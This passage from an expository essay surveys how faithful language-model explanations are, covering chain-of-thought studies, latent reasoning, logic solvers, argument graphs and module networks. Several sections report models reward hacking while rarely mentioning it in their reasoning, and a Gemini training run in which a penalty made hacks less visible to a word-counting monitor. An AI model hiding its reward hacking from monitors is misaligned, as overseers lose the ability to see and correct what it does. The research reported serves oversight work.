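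To discourage the smaller model from ignoring the explanations, Wang and colleagues sometimes hide them or replace some of their words with random ones. In these cases, training aims for a less confident answer:

Q′ = (1 − ε)Q + εU

Q gives the correct option a probability of 1, U gives every option the same probability, and ε controls how much confidence the model should lose. With five options and an illustrative ε of 0.5, the target is 0.6 for the correct option and 0.1 for each of the others.

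The researchers reported better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. They also reported that PINTO's explanations were more faithful than those of competing systems. They measured faithfulness by how well the explanations helped another model predict PINTO's answers. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation can help predict an answer without having caused it.

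A model could also satisfy the training objective without using the meaning of the explanation. It could learn to be unconfident whenever the explanation is missing or garbled, and to use a shortcut in the question whenever the explanation looks normal. Swapping in a well-written explanation that supports a different option would better test whether the meaning affects the model's answer.

PINTO's design also assumes that a language model will have trouble finding true facts that support a wrong option. Stronger models can probably write more convincing arguments for wrong answers, which would make their explanations less useful for telling the options apart.

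### Chain of thought

Most current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They choose each word of the answer using both the question and the steps written so far. Because they can still use the question directly, their answer may not depend on the steps.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that written reasoning can omit what influenced a model's answer. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then became more likely to answer (A) to new questions, but their written reasoning justified the answer on other grounds. Across several such manipulations, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Both models are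 long obsolete, and neither was trained to reason before answering, as later models are.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. There were six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and metadata that contained it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they corrected for switches expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

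They also trained a model in environments where it could earn the reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task (reward hacking). The model learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the loophole in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. A person who read the reasoning to find out what the model had learned would usually have been misled.

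These rates measure how often written reasoning reveals something a model can use without writing anything down. A hint supplies the answer in a few words, much as "not" does in an NLI dataset. But a model may be unable to finish a calculation with many steps without writing down the intermediate results. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to be faithful on hard problems than on questions with an easy shortcut, which makes it less useful for finding shortcuts.

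### What a penalty did to a Gemini model's reasoning

Penalizing a model for bad reasons that appear in its written reasoning can remove the evidence and leave the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

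Suppose that the hacks also became 26% more frequent, so that there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, although the model was hacking more. A person who read the reasoning carefully could still have caught almost two thirds of the hacks.

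In a similar run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But the first run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Other kinds of training don't always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that models learned to obscure their reasoning in some earlier studies, while in others it stayed readable despite the pressure of training. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability that didn't exist when Gemini came out. Developers could therefore have overestimated how much its reasoning revealed.

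### Reasoning without words

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors that they never turn into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth to reason outside the usual sequence of steps. Such a model fails the first condition unless researchers can translate its vectors.

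Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two related methods, Coconut and CODI, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026). A model trained with either method feeds its last-layer vector back in as the next input six times before writing its answer. The researchers applied both methods to GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

On two sets of logic problems, the hidden steps were mostly unnecessary. Cutting them short or skipping them entirely almost never changed the models' answers. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it before their answers settled, so the written steps affected the answers, at least in these small models.

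The hidden steps did matter for arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers calculated which words each hidden vector would have produced if the model had written a word at that step. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order, each as the most likely word at its step.

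They then searched for complete correct solutions among the ten most likely words at each step and the numbers in the question. They found one for 65–93% of the problems that the models got right, depending on the model, and for 24–36% of those the models got wrong. As a check, they also searched for solutions to other problems and found them only 2–8% of the time.

A second method doesn't require knowing the solution in advance. If a vector seems to encode 10 × 3 = 30, a researcher can change the number of crosswords in the question from 3 to 5 and check whether the vector now encodes 50. For GPT-2 trained with Coconut, this method confirmed a full chain of steps for 93% of correctly answered problems when at least one of three such edits had to work for each step, and for 67% when all three had to work.

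These results suggest that some hidden reasoning is easier to read than the word "hidden" implies, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models used the steps identified in them. Changing the question shows that a vector changes with the calculation, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on that vector. The models had also learned from written solutions, which may have led them to keep the same steps in hidden form. A model that develops hidden reasoning without such examples could be much harder to read.

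Readable steps also did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. The researchers trained models that could answer with either written or hidden steps. On the arithmetic problems, these models were between 3.5 and 29.3 points more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning, though they were faster with hidden steps.

### Translating text into logic

A logical formula can meet the second condition strictly. A language model translates the text into formulas, and a separate program, called a solver, works out what follows from them. The solver receives only the formulas, so it can't use any cue in the text that they leave out.

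The argument about Google can serve as an example. Let C mean that people can choose not to use Google, R that other search engines redirect to Google, and M that Google is a harmful monopoly. The reason and the correct warrant become the premises C and ¬R, where ¬ means "not". They support the claim only with the help of a rule:

(C ∧ ¬R) → ¬M

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". From the two premises and the rule, a solver can prove ¬M, that Google is not a harmful monopoly. If the alternative warrant R replaces ¬R, the rule no longer applies and the proof fails. With a second rule, R → M, the solver can prove the opposite claim from the alternative warrant. The system would answer the original question and its mirrored version correctly, which BERT could not do.

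The proof is completely checkable, but the rule isn't in the text. A language model has to supply it, and that model may have a shortcut of its own. For instance, it could settle on the wrong warrant because of some cue in the wording and then write a rule to match:

(C ∧ R) → ¬M

The solver would accept this and prove ¬M from C and R. The inference is valid, and only the rule is wrong. The readable step is useful here because anyone who reads the rule in words can see that it makes no sense, since people can't really avoid Google if every other search engine redirects to it.

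Logic can also represent the relations that concept scores leave out. The correct translation of "The doctor was paid by the actor" is Paid(actor, doctor). A translator that relies on word order might write Paid(doctor, actor), and the solver would then conclude that the doctor paid the actor. A person can find this mistake by comparing the formula with the sentence, whereas with BERT's vectors the same mistake only shows up as a wrong label.

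Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind, *Logic-LM*, which sends the solver's error messages back to the language model so it can correct its formulas. This catches formulas the solver can't process, but Paid(doctor, actor) is well formed, so it causes no error message. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) translates the same problem several times and takes a majority vote on the results. That helps with random mistakes, but not with mistakes the translator makes every time.

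LINC's results also show how much its accuracy depends on the translation. On ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems in simple, regular English, GPT-4 was 26 points more accurate with LINC than with a chain of thought. On FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in more natural language, the two methods performed about equally well. Some failures came from translations that left out facts implicit in the text. Readers supply such facts without noticing, so they can easily miss their absence from a list of formulas.

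### Argument graphs

Many arguments don't fit strict logic, because their premises make a conclusion more likely without proving it. An argument graph shows statements as points, connected by arrows for support and attack. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built a system that produces such graphs through a series of prompts. It lists the statements in a text, identifies the main conclusion, and then looks for the premises that support or attack each statement. Further steps can add unstated premises and mark objections to an inference. For example, if someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained, "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an objection to that inference, not to the premise that the lawn is wet.

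In one example, a teacher will have to approve all students because the college doesn't want to lose tuition fees. The graph adds the unstated premise that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion may find that this premise is the weak point.

The researchers measured translation errors by comparing their graphs with a textbook author's diagrams of 42 short arguments.

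| Part of the graph | Result |
|---|---|
| Main conclusion | 92.5% correct |
| Statements found (F1) | 75.7 |
| Links between statements | 80.6% correct |

Some of these discrepancies are harmless, since the system often merged two sentences that the textbook kept apart. But the figure for links covers only cases where the system had found at least two of the right statements. If errors were independent, all the links in a three-link argument would be right only about half the time (0.806³ = 0.52).

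The system did much worse on standard benchmarks, where it had to reproduce the exact boundaries of each statement. On abstracts of medical trials, it scored an F1 of 59.7 for finding statements and 20.8 for linking them. On students' persuasive essays, the scores were 33.0 and 0.4. When the researchers supplied the correct statements, the linking scores rose to 51.5 on the abstracts and 22.9 on the essays. Strict boundaries therefore explain much of the problem but not all of it, especially in the longer essays.

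Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that graphs of the same text varied considerably between runs. Two reviewers gave the textbook graphs an average of 2.92 out of 3 for faithfulness, which means that the graphs added little that wasn't in the text. The score doesn't measure whether the graphs explain a decision, since the system doesn't make one. A classifier built on the system would need a further rule to turn each graph into a label.

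*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the work to the user. The system extracts claims, evidence, warrants and objections from a set of documents and keeps this record unchanged. The user builds an argument in a separate, editable graph. A language model can suggest additions, which enter the graph only if the user accepts them.

In one GroundWork scenario, the system finds 16 pieces of evidence that a redesigned cancer therapy helps patients and four against. Sorting the evidence by source shows that 12 of the 16 supporting pieces come from preclinical studies in mice. In a clinical trial, the response rate was lower with the therapy (27.7%) than without it (36.0%). The argument for the therapy depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to people. None of the documents states this warrant, so GroundWork marks it as inferred. If the user questions it, the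 count of supporting evidence changes immediately.

This meets the fourth condition better than most concept models, because the user can see which evidence the count includes. However, a language model decides whether each piece of evidence supports or opposes a claim, and that judgement is as opaque as any other classifier's. The user can override it, but only after noticing that it is wrong. Support for GroundWork's usefulness comes from three scenarios by its developers and feedback from four professionals. The professionals pointed out that evidence can have a clear role in an argument and still deserve little weight, for instance if it is out of date.

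### Modules that don't do what their names say

A solver follows fixed rules, but some systems also use neural networks for the steps of the program. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) examined such neural module networks in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. To decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a pair of pictures, a network of this kind might run the program

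count(find[dogs]) = count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

Each named operation is a small neural network. The program is easy to read and suggests that the system finds the dogs, then picks out the black ones and compares the two numbers.

The researchers checked each module's output and found that it often didn't match the module's name. A network could answer the question correctly even though "find" had not found the dogs and "filter" had not selected the black ones. Training had rewarded only the final answer, so the work could be split among the modules in other ways. For the same reason, a classifier's internal vectors can be rotated without changing any label.

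This result is a reason for caution about any system in which a readable plan directs opaque modules. The plan shows which modules ran and in what order, but only testing can show whether each module does what its name suggests. Subramanian and colleagues made the modules' behavior match their names considerably better, with little loss of accuracy, by also training them on correct intermediate outputs and limiting what each could compute. This approach requires people to specify what each step should produce, which end-to-end fine-tuning was supposed to make unnecessary.

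The table compares the three kinds of step on the four conditions.

| Condition | Selected passage | Written reasoning | Logical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can read it | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some training |
| The decision depends on nothing else | Only if the second network receives the bare words | Not in a chain of thought, since the model also sees the question | Yes, if a solver computes the answer |
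| Each part means what it appears to mean | The words do, but their selection can encode the label | Not reliably, since models often leave out a cue they used | Only if the translation is correct |
| Editing a part changes the decision accordingly | Not if the networks share a code | Not guaranteed, since the model can ignore the text | Yes, by the rules of logic |
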